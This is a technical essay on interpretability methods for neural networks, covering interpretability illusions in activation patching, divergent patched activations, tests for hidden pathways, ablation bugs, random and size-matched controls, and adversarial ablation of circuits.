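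Hase and colleagues had already found that ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that does not seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues' result offers an explanation, since the edit can create a new route to the answer. Such an edit is acceptable if the goal is to change the model, but its success is not evidence that the edited layer stored the original fact.

### Are these effects illusions?

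Makelov and colleagues call such results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the results as ordinary facts about how networks represent information.

Their first objection is that the splitting test also rejects the toy network's third unit, which carries the computation. That unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along the connected part raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the full change.

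This figure depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length of about 0.45. Patching along a direction normally involves first scaling the direction to length 1. The output is then 5, and the third unit passes the test. Rescaling therefore removes the problem in this example, although Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that it would make the problem worse.

However, the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also passes the splitting test after rescaling. The toy network has only one output, so the connected parts of this direction and of the third unit both point along the output weights, (0, 2, 1). The toy example therefore can't show whether the test works. An MLP layer has hundreds of outputs, so the connected parts of two directions can differ in more than scale.

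Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. The MLP patch made GPT-2 small predict the other name on only 4.2% of prompts, although the model normally answers 91.6% correctly. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They warn that a large percentage drop in the logit difference can be trivial. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the prediction stays the same.

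That warning does not fit these prompts well. Their logit difference averaged about 3.3, so a typical drop of 46.7% would be about 1.5. Makelov and colleagues also argue against expecting a single component to reverse the answer, since four heads write the position signal. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got the other name on about 4% of prompts with the MLP and 70% with the residual stream. The two groups therefore agree on the measurements and agree that the MLP contributes little information about name order.

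The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction trained this way may only return one particular answer, and would probably not work on other facts. The name-order direction did work on new names and templates.

The main disagreement is about what counts as a network's own mechanism. Wu and colleagues argue that a real representation can include a disconnected part, because differences between inputs naturally spread into directions that later layers ignore. They also note that the toy network can be seen as computing x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways.

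Makelov and colleagues themselves show that the toy network has no uniquely correct description. If one axis points along (1, 1, 0), the activation along it is x/√2 and its output weight is √2, so their product is x. The other two axes can be chosen so that one has an output weight of zero and the other is always inactive, which means the supposedly misleading direction carries the whole computation.

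Makelov and colleagues argue that a similar redescription of a transformer would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. They prefer to keep components separate because heads and MLP layers seem to do different things. They concede that the MLP in layer 8 might contain two real signals that cancel. But given their argument for how common these directions are, every MLP layer between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair, which they find implausible.

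Wu and colleagues are right that the patch shows how the network responds to the patched activation. But the experiment with random weights shows that this response need not reflect anything the layer has learned. So although the direction in layer 8 can be used to influence the model's answer, this is not good evidence that the MLP helps produce the answer on ordinary prompts.

### Harmless and harmful departures from natural activations

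Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study the same problem more generally in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They call a patched activation divergent if it lies outside the range that the network produces naturally.

Suppose a network's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). Patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) combines two natural activations into (1, 1), which lies outside the circle at a distance of √2 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that enough such patches will produce an activation outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. They also found divergence from natural activations in practice with three common methods: patching along the average difference between two groups, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and a version of DAS.

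Divergence is harmless if it does not affect later computation. For example, if a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adding a vector d to the input does not change the product when Wd = 0. Grant and colleagues call divergence "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway that gives the expected answer, or changes the network's behaviour in a way the experiment does not detect.

An intervention can invalidate one claim without affecting another. If it changes two terms in a sum by +3 and −3, the layer's output stays the same, so a claim about the whole layer is unaffected, but a claim about either term would be wrong.

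Grant and colleagues propose a counterfactual latent loss, a training penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. The penalty reduced the divergence between the two in a 7-billion-parameter language model without making the patches less accurate. A version that applies only to the directions carrying the feature improved results on unfamiliar inputs in synthetic tasks. They present the loss as a first step because it reduces divergence in general without identifying which part is harmful.

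A misleading patch can even produce an activation closer to the natural ones than a patch to a unit the network uses. In the toy network, every natural activation has the form (t, 0, t). The misleading patch produces (3, 2, 1), which is about 2.4 from the nearest natural activation. Patching the working third unit produces (1, 0, 5), which is about 2.8 away.

### Testing for hidden pathways

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance identifies misleading patches in language models. They added hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B so that they had known cases to test against. Each pathway responds only when activity along some direction exceeds its maximum on the test prompts. The pathway therefore contributes nothing on those prompts, but a patch can activate it.

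They then patched the residual stream to change a verb's number or a pronoun's gender. They counted a patch as succeeding by the wrong mechanism if it gave the expected answer but the answer flipped when they switched off the planted pathways.

Two common measures of distance from natural activations could not identify patches that worked through the wrong mechanism. On the pronoun task, their AUC was between 0.21 and 0.46, below chance, so these patches tended to be closer to natural activations. The best AUC on either task was 0.62. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) uses a different control: random changes of the same size as the intervention.

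Liu and Chen had more success comparing activations after the patch. They repeated the patched run but limited each later MLP neuron to its range in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the preference for that answer disappeared. Unlike freezing, this lets each neuron respond within that range.

When the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges, the AUC was between 0.82 and 1.00. Some of this success is built in, because the limits nearly switch off one type of pathway, and Liu and Chen also define a wrong-mechanism success by switching the pathway off. In a harder test, where every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Comparing combinations of neurons with similar natural runs helped in some models, but not reliably.

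Methods that search for a successful patch are especially likely to use hidden pathways. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with the more easily detectable pathways, and 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2 small, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%.

In models without planted pathways, the problem was much rarer. At most 0.8% of successful patches in GPT-2 small and the Pythia models relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. When Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions known to carry the feature in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes at the last token on the verb task relied on such neurons. Patches that rely on out-of-range neurons are only candidates for wrong-mechanism successes, because these models have no planted pathway to switch off as a check.

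The low rates in the other models may also be underestimates, because pathways that keep every neuron within its normal range could go undetected. These experiments patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer misleading results, so the experiments do not show that patching inside MLP layers is equally safe.

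## Testing one claim with several methods

An intervention can have a large effect because it activates a pathway the network does not normally use, or a small effect because a backup pathway compensates. A researcher testing the claim that component C matters for behaviour B therefore needs several measurements that fail in different ways.

The claim itself is ambiguous. "C matters" could mean that the intact network gets its answer partly through C, or that the network would do worse without C. The name movers in GPT-2 small fit the first meaning much better than the second. The researcher also has to fix the prompts and the measure, for example the average logit difference on a set of IOI prompts. After that, the test could run as follows:

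1. Check that the code changes C's output and nothing else.
2. Measure C's direct effect in the intact run.
3. Ablate C with several replacement values, such as zeros, a mean and outputs from other inputs.
4. Noise C in the normal run and denoise it in the corrupted run.
5. Ablate C again while freezing later components, first all of them and then one group at a time.
6. Ablate C together with suspected partners, and compare the damage with the sum of the separate damages.
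7. Compare the effects with those of matched random controls, on prompts that played no part in choosing C.

Freezing everything after C, including the normalization scale, measures the lost direct effect again, so this part of step 5 mostly checks the calculation in step 2. Freezing one group at a time is more informative because it shows which later components compensated for the loss. The normalization can be one of these groups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, fixing only the normalization scales raised the AUC for finding the IOI backups from 0.941 to 0.983, mainly because the effects of the other heads no longer grew.

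### Checking what the code removes

An attention layer in GPT-2 small concatenates the outputs of its 12 heads into one vector and multiplies it by an output matrix. To ablate one head, the code has to zero that head's slice of the vector before the multiplication, because each number in the result can contain contributions from all 12 heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes an existing implementation that zeroed a slice of the same size after the multiplication.

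Suppose two heads output 2 and 1, and the matrix computes their sum and difference, giving (3, 1). Without the first head, the result should be (1, −1), and without the second, it should be (2, 2). Zeroing the first number of the result gives (0, 1), which matches neither.

Huang compared the two versions on prompts where GPT-2 small had to complete a repeated sequence of four words. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects measured with the misplaced code had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones. The two versions' lists of the five heads with the largest effects had no head in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001, and the top-five lists again did not overlap.

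Every later step that uses the same code would repeat this error, and changing the replacement value would not correct it. Huang's remedy is a short automatic test that checks whether the code zeroes exactly the chosen slice of the matrix's input, leaves every other number unchanged, and restores the original output when switched off. The test also works for newer models in which several heads share keys and values, because each head still has its own slice of this input. Kousar and Zia similarly ran images through their full pipeline without an intervention and confirmed that the predictions stayed the same.

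The measure needs checking too. GPT-2 small completed 99.5% of Huang's word sequences correctly but none of the addition problems used for comparison. Accuracy on the addition problems cannot fall, and accuracy on the word sequences can stay the same even when the model becomes less confident in the right answer. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, which can change in both cases.

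### From results to explanations

The table lists the main patterns that the procedure can produce.

| Pattern of results | Likely explanation | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| High direct effect, small drop, large drop with later components frozen | Compensation | Whether later components supply the answer, suppress it less, or only gain from rescaling |
| Direct effect near zero, large drop, almost no drop with later components frozen | C works through later components | Which information C passes on, and whether the replacement value disturbed its readers |
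| Zero ablation large, other replacements small | Spoofing, often through the loss of a constant offset | Whether the varying part of C's output is redundant or unused |
| Denoising large, noising small | Redundancy | Which component overlaps with C, and whether it is active in the intact run |
| Noising large, denoising small | C depends on other components | Which components those are |
| Single drops small, joint drop much larger than their sum | Redundancy | Which component the intact network relies on, and whether any joint change of that size would do the same |
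| Drop no larger than from a size-matched random change | The drop is not specific to what C computes | Whether C matters as part of a group, and whether the random change was unusually harmful |
| Drop larger than for random components, but similar on unrelated tasks | C is a general-purpose part | What C does for each task |
| All effects small | C is probably irrelevant | Whether C has a partner that nobody included |

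One component can fit several rows. Head 9.9, a name mover, has a large effect under denoising and a small one under noising, and removing its group does far more damage when the backups are removed too. These results support each other because they come from different runs. A high direct effect also agrees with a large drop when everything else is frozen, but this agreement adds little evidence because the two are almost the same measurement.

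The last row is the weakest basis for a conclusion because showing that a component is irrelevant depends on having tried the right combinations, while a single clear effect can show that it does something.

A small effect can also arise because different prompts use different components, a cause the table doesn't list. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes such a case for SAE features in Gemma-2-2B on the IOI task. Ablating the 256 features that ranked highly on at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats (units of the natural logarithm). The shared features probably encode the sentence template, and the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

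### Why agreement between replacement values does not rule out redundancy

Researchers often repeat an ablation with a second or third replacement value to show that a result is robust. *Criterion I5 — Confound Control*, an entry in an online set of standards for interpretability research, calls for running mean, zero and resample ablation side by side. If all three do comparable damage, the entry takes this as proof that the damage did not come from the mean value disturbing later components.

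Three ablation methods can all give small effects for a component that matters, because all three can trigger the same backup. Suppose the output is y = a + b, where a is the component's output, normally 1, and the backup b supplies whatever is missing, so b = 1 − a. Replacing a with 0, 0.5 or any other number leaves y at 1, so every method gives an effect of zero.

An active duplicate, as in the OR gate, hides the effect in the same way. Zero, mean and resample ablation all let the rest of the network respond, so they miss the same effects, even when used together.

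The operator test in *Conditional Co-Ablation* supports this argument with a trained model. The experimenters searched for the eight documented IOI backups with two rankings of the heads, one by the effect of ablating each head alone and one by the growth of that effect once the name movers were gone. They repeated both with four replacement values:

| Ranking | Zero | Mean | Resample | Gaussian |
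|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of single ablation | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| Growth after removing the name movers | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

The numbers are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance. The mean is the average of a head's outputs at all positions of 96 IOI prompts. The resampled value is the head's output at one random position in those prompts, and the Gaussian value is noise with the same mean and spread. The experimenters drew each random value once and used it both with and without the name movers, so that a difference between two draws could not be mistaken for growth.

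Single ablation identifies the backups noticeably better with means than with zeros as replacement values, perhaps because zeros cause more unrelated damage. But even its best result is far below the worst result for the conditional ranking. A researcher who had tried all four replacement values on single heads would have had four poor rankings, and their rough agreement would have been no reason to trust them.

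The high scores in the second row also suggest that the same backups respond whichever value replaces the name movers, but they don't show that the backups respond equally strongly in each case. The test covers only one circuit in one small model, and it did not include the matched prompts on which Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that several backups barely responded.

Disagreement between replacement values is more useful than agreement. If replacing a component's output with zeros does much more damage than replacing it with its mean, the constant part of the output matters or the zeros themselves did harm. If every replacement value gives a small effect, the next step should be a different kind of test, such as denoising or joint ablation.

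*Criterion I5* also requires that ablating a component alone do as much damage as ablating its whole circuit. Redundant components would fail this condition, including name movers, even though a name mover copies the answer in the intact model. The condition suits a circuit in which each step depends on the one before.

### Matched random controls

A drop in performance means little unless the researcher knows what ablating other components would do. Huang used 200 of the word sequences, half to choose the five heads with the largest effects and half to measure those effects again. Using the same prompts for both would favour heads that happened to have large effects on those prompts.

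On the new prompts, ablating one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen heads. Their average effects were 0.029 and 0.051 nats, and none of the 2,000 sets reached 0.412. The second control matters because four of the five chosen heads are in the first two layers, where a change can disturb all later layers.

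Huang also tested whether the heads are specific to copying by subtracting their effect on the addition problems from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, compared with an average of 0.011 for random sets, but about 8% of the random sets had a difference at least as large. In a larger run with 500 prompts, which Huang had committed to in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056, and about 27% of the random sets matched it. The heads of DistilGPT2 clearly passed the same test. But addition is a weak comparison for GPT-2 small because the model solved none of the problems, so it had no working ability for an ablation to damage.

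These controls guard against overrating an ordinary head, but the method can still underrate a redundant one. Huang never ablated the five heads together. Each control averages single-head effects that Huang had already measured, so the 2,000 control sets required no extra runs. A redundant head has only a small effect when ablated alone, so it cannot stand out in this comparison.

The result may reflect this problem. Induction heads typically complete repeated sequences, yet none of the five heads is an induction head in the IOI circuit. Perhaps several induction heads can stand in for each other, so zeroing one has little effect. Zeroing early heads may also do so much general harm that they rank above the induction heads. Huang only zeroed heads one at a time, so the data cannot separate the two explanations.

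### Size-matched changes

Comparing against random heads controls for the researcher's choice of component. Kousar and Zia instead control for the size and position of the change. They studied MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process tokens in order and carry a running state.

Replacing a block's output x with its mean adds the change Δ = mean − x to the residual stream. Kousar and Zia compared this with a control that adds the same numbers in a shuffled order. If Δ is (3, 0, −4), for example, the control might add (−4, 3, 0). Both vectors have length 5 and are added at the same point, but the shuffled one no longer corresponds to what the block computed. If both changes do equal damage, this shows that the network is sensitive at that point but is little evidence about the block's content.

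Ablating the attention block L2B4 lowered the smallest MambaVision model's accuracy by 1.13 percentage points on 50,000 images, more than ablating any other block, so a standard analysis would call it the most important. But the shuffled changes lowered accuracy even more, by 1.29 points on average, and a second control that flips the signs of random entries lowered it by 1.35.

Kousar and Zia also tested whether real and shuffled damage are equal in general, since failing to find a difference does not show there is none. They fixed a margin of 0.10 points before the main runs. Averaged over the model's 12 blocks, the difference was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016, well inside the margin.

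The same test did detect differences in two classifiers built only from attention. In DeiT-Small, ablating a layer did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled change, and in Swin-T the largest such gap was about 1 point. MambaVision differs partly because losing any single block does little damage. Relative to the damage, the differences between real and shuffled ablations were about as large in the smallest MambaVision model (0.20) as in Swin-T (0.24), but much larger in DeiT-Small (0.91).

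These experiments give another reason to distrust agreement between replacement values. In MambaVision, resample ablation ranked the 12 blocks almost exactly as mean ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.96, but both rankings mostly reflected where the network is fragile. Resampling did somewhat more damage, as expected, because the distance between two outputs is typically about √2 times the distance between one output and the mean.

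The control has its own weaknesses. Shuffling can move large numbers into positions that are normally small, which later layers may handle badly. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled change lowered performance by 10.1 points, compared with only 1.4 for the real ablation. Flipping signs avoids this problem because every entry keeps its size, but it leaves about half of the entries unchanged from the real ablation. Results from a single shuffle can also be misleading. With one shuffle, three blocks of the largest MambaVision model seemed to have content-specific effects of 0.12 to 0.14 points, but these fell to between 0.00 and 0.09 when Kousar and Zia averaged over ten shuffles.

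A block whose ablation does no more damage than its control may still matter as part of a group. Ablating all six attention blocks of the smallest model lowered performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from ablating each block separately. Kousar and Zia also shuffled all six blocks' changes together, using the same order within each stage to keep the changes aligned. This caused a loss of 7.8 points, 2.5 times the sum of the losses from shuffling each block's changes separately. Most of the damage from ablating the group therefore depends on what the blocks compute.

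Of the four pairs of blocks that interacted most strongly, only one showed significantly more joint damage than its aligned control could explain. A joint drop larger than the sum of the separate drops therefore does not always indicate redundancy. If damage grows with the square of the total change, two equal and aligned changes that each cause a damage of 1 will together cause a damage of 4, even if neither block backs up the other.

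### Results that hold under several methods

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* combines random controls, other tasks and two replacement values. It covers six tasks and five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, a gradient method selected the 10% of components that seemed most important. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected on at least half of the prompts. The experimenters then measured accuracy on 200 other prompts.

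They compared ablating the circuit with ablating random components outside it, matched in number and type. Under zero ablation, the accuracy drop was larger for the circuits than for the controls, by an average of 56% of the intact accuracy. Under mean ablation the difference was 59%, so by this test the circuits matter. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit, by 0.7 points with zeros and 1.6 points with means. The circuits of different tasks overlap heavily, and the components they share are mostly MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits are MLP layers.

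Circuits of individual neurons gave the opposite result. With zero ablation, a task lost 29.4 points more when its own circuit was ablated than when another task's was. With mean ablation, the difference was 36.1 points. Across all pairs of tasks, the drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP layers and 0.86 for circuits of neurons. The contrast between coarse and fine components therefore does not come from the choice of zero ablation.

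The random controls are less convincing for the two Gemma models. Each has only 26 MLP layers, and its circuits contain about 20 or more of them, so too few remain outside a circuit to form a control with the same number and type of components. Substituting attention heads for the missing MLP layers would probably make the control too mild.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found similarly specific neurons in larger models. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest estimated effects, replaced their activations with values from a matched input with a different answer, and tested the model on every other task.

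Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when both tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5% when they came from different domains. Language neurons were the most selective. Ablating them lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by under 0.5% in other domains. Han and colleagues report similar results with mean and zero ablation.

Redundancy makes ablation effects smaller, so it cannot explain the large drops within domains. But the claim that the domains use separate neurons also depends on the small drops between domains, and for these, agreement among the three replacement values is weaker evidence. If a language neuron also contributed to arithmetic but other neurons could take over its role there, all three methods would show a small drop. The limited overlap between the selected groups (3.0% between domains, 12.9% within them) does not rule this out, because the gradient estimates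 used to select the neurons can also miss redundant ones. It could help to ablate the formal-reasoning neurons partly, so that some accuracy remains, and check whether also ablating the language neurons then has a larger effect.

### Cost, chance and conflicting answers

Seven steps are more work than one ablation, but most of them take little compute for a single claim. The direct effect needs only the intact run, and noising and denoising need a handful of runs per prompt. Even searching all heads is practical. With 48 prompts on one GPU, the two scans in *Conditional Co-Ablation* took about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Sixteen prompts were enough for an AUC of 0.931 on the IOI backups.

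Controls for joint ablations take more compute. Huang could reuse single-head effects for the random sets, but the effect of ablating five heads together can't be inferred from their separate effects, so each random group needs its own run. Kousar and Zia needed 14 minutes to test one block with six control changes on all 50,000 images. Searching for unknown partners is harder still, especially among millions of learned features.

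Running more tests also raises the chance of a false positive. If each of seven independent tests has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at the same threshold would produce about seven false positives even if no head mattered. Kousar and Zia corrected for the number of blocks with the Holm procedure, which compares the smallest of 12 p-values with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on. For L2B4, the difference between real and shuffled damage was significant before this correction but not after it. Researchers can also reduce the problem by writing down in advance which pattern the claim predicts. Huang's larger run shows the benefit, because it weakened a result that a less careful study might have reported as a trend.

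A harder objection is that the tests sometimes give conflicting results. Averaging them into one importance score doesn't resolve the conflict, because the tests measure different things. Head 9.9, for example, has a denoising effect of 2.575 and a noising effect of 0.294. The average, 1.43, measures neither what the head can contribute on its own nor what the network loses without it.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* contains a similar conflict between four tests of the same selection methods. Each method chose eight heads as possible backups for the name movers:

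| How the heads were chosen | AUC for documented backups | Loss when frozen | Gap in response | Distance from removing the backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effect after removing the name movers | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Size of effect after removing the name movers | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| At random | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.24 |

The third column of numbers comes from a test of completeness. The experimenters added the eight heads to a circuit without backups, removed the name movers, and compared the resulting drop with the drop in the full model. The gap between the two drops was 0.47 before they added any heads. Smaller numbers are better in both this column and the final one.

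Choosing heads by the size of their effect gives the smallest gap, but freezing those heads hardly affects the repair, and removing random heads resembles removing the real backups more closely than removing the chosen heads does. The chosen heads make the circuit respond by the right amount, but for the wrong reason. Averaging the four columns would hide this. Reporting each result next to the question it answers, and treating conflicts as patterns that need an explanation, is more informative.

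### Letting an adversary choose what to ablate

All the joint tests so far depend on choosing the right group by hand or from a ranking. An optimization procedure, called the adversary, can instead search for the most damaging ablation.

The idea addresses a weakness in the usual test of a circuit, which ablates everything outside the circuit at once. In a large network, a researcher can often find a small circuit that passes because the effects of the ablated parts cancel. Suppose the output is y = k + p + n, with k = 2, p = 3 and n = −3. Ablating p and n together leaves y at 2, so k alone looks like a complete explanation, but ablating only p changes y to −1.

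In the adversarial version, the researcher chooses which components to keep intact, and an adversary searches by gradient ascent for the combination of other components whose ablation raises the loss most. A circuit passes only if it still works under the worst combination the adversary finds. In the example, the adversary would ablate p and leave n intact, and the circuit would fail.

An unrestricted adversary can also break a correct circuit by finding a combination for each input that turns small random contributions into a large error. One remedy is to require a single combination for a whole batch of inputs, which makes the noise in any one input harder to exploit.

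The same method could test a claim that component C is irrelevant. The adversary would look for other components whose removal makes C's ablation as damaging as possible, which should reveal a duplicate or a backup even if no one suspected one. The result would depend on where the search starts. For the smooth OR gate y = a + b − ab, both gradients are zero when a and b are fully on, so a search starting from the intact network would not move. If both start at half strength, each gradient is 0.5 and the search can proceed.

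An adversarial search looks for the worst case, and the combination it finds may never match anything the network does on real inputs. If p and n always cancel, it is debatable whether an explanation of the network's answers has to include them. Gradient ascent can also miss the worst combination, so a circuit that survives has passed a harder test than usual but may still be incomplete.
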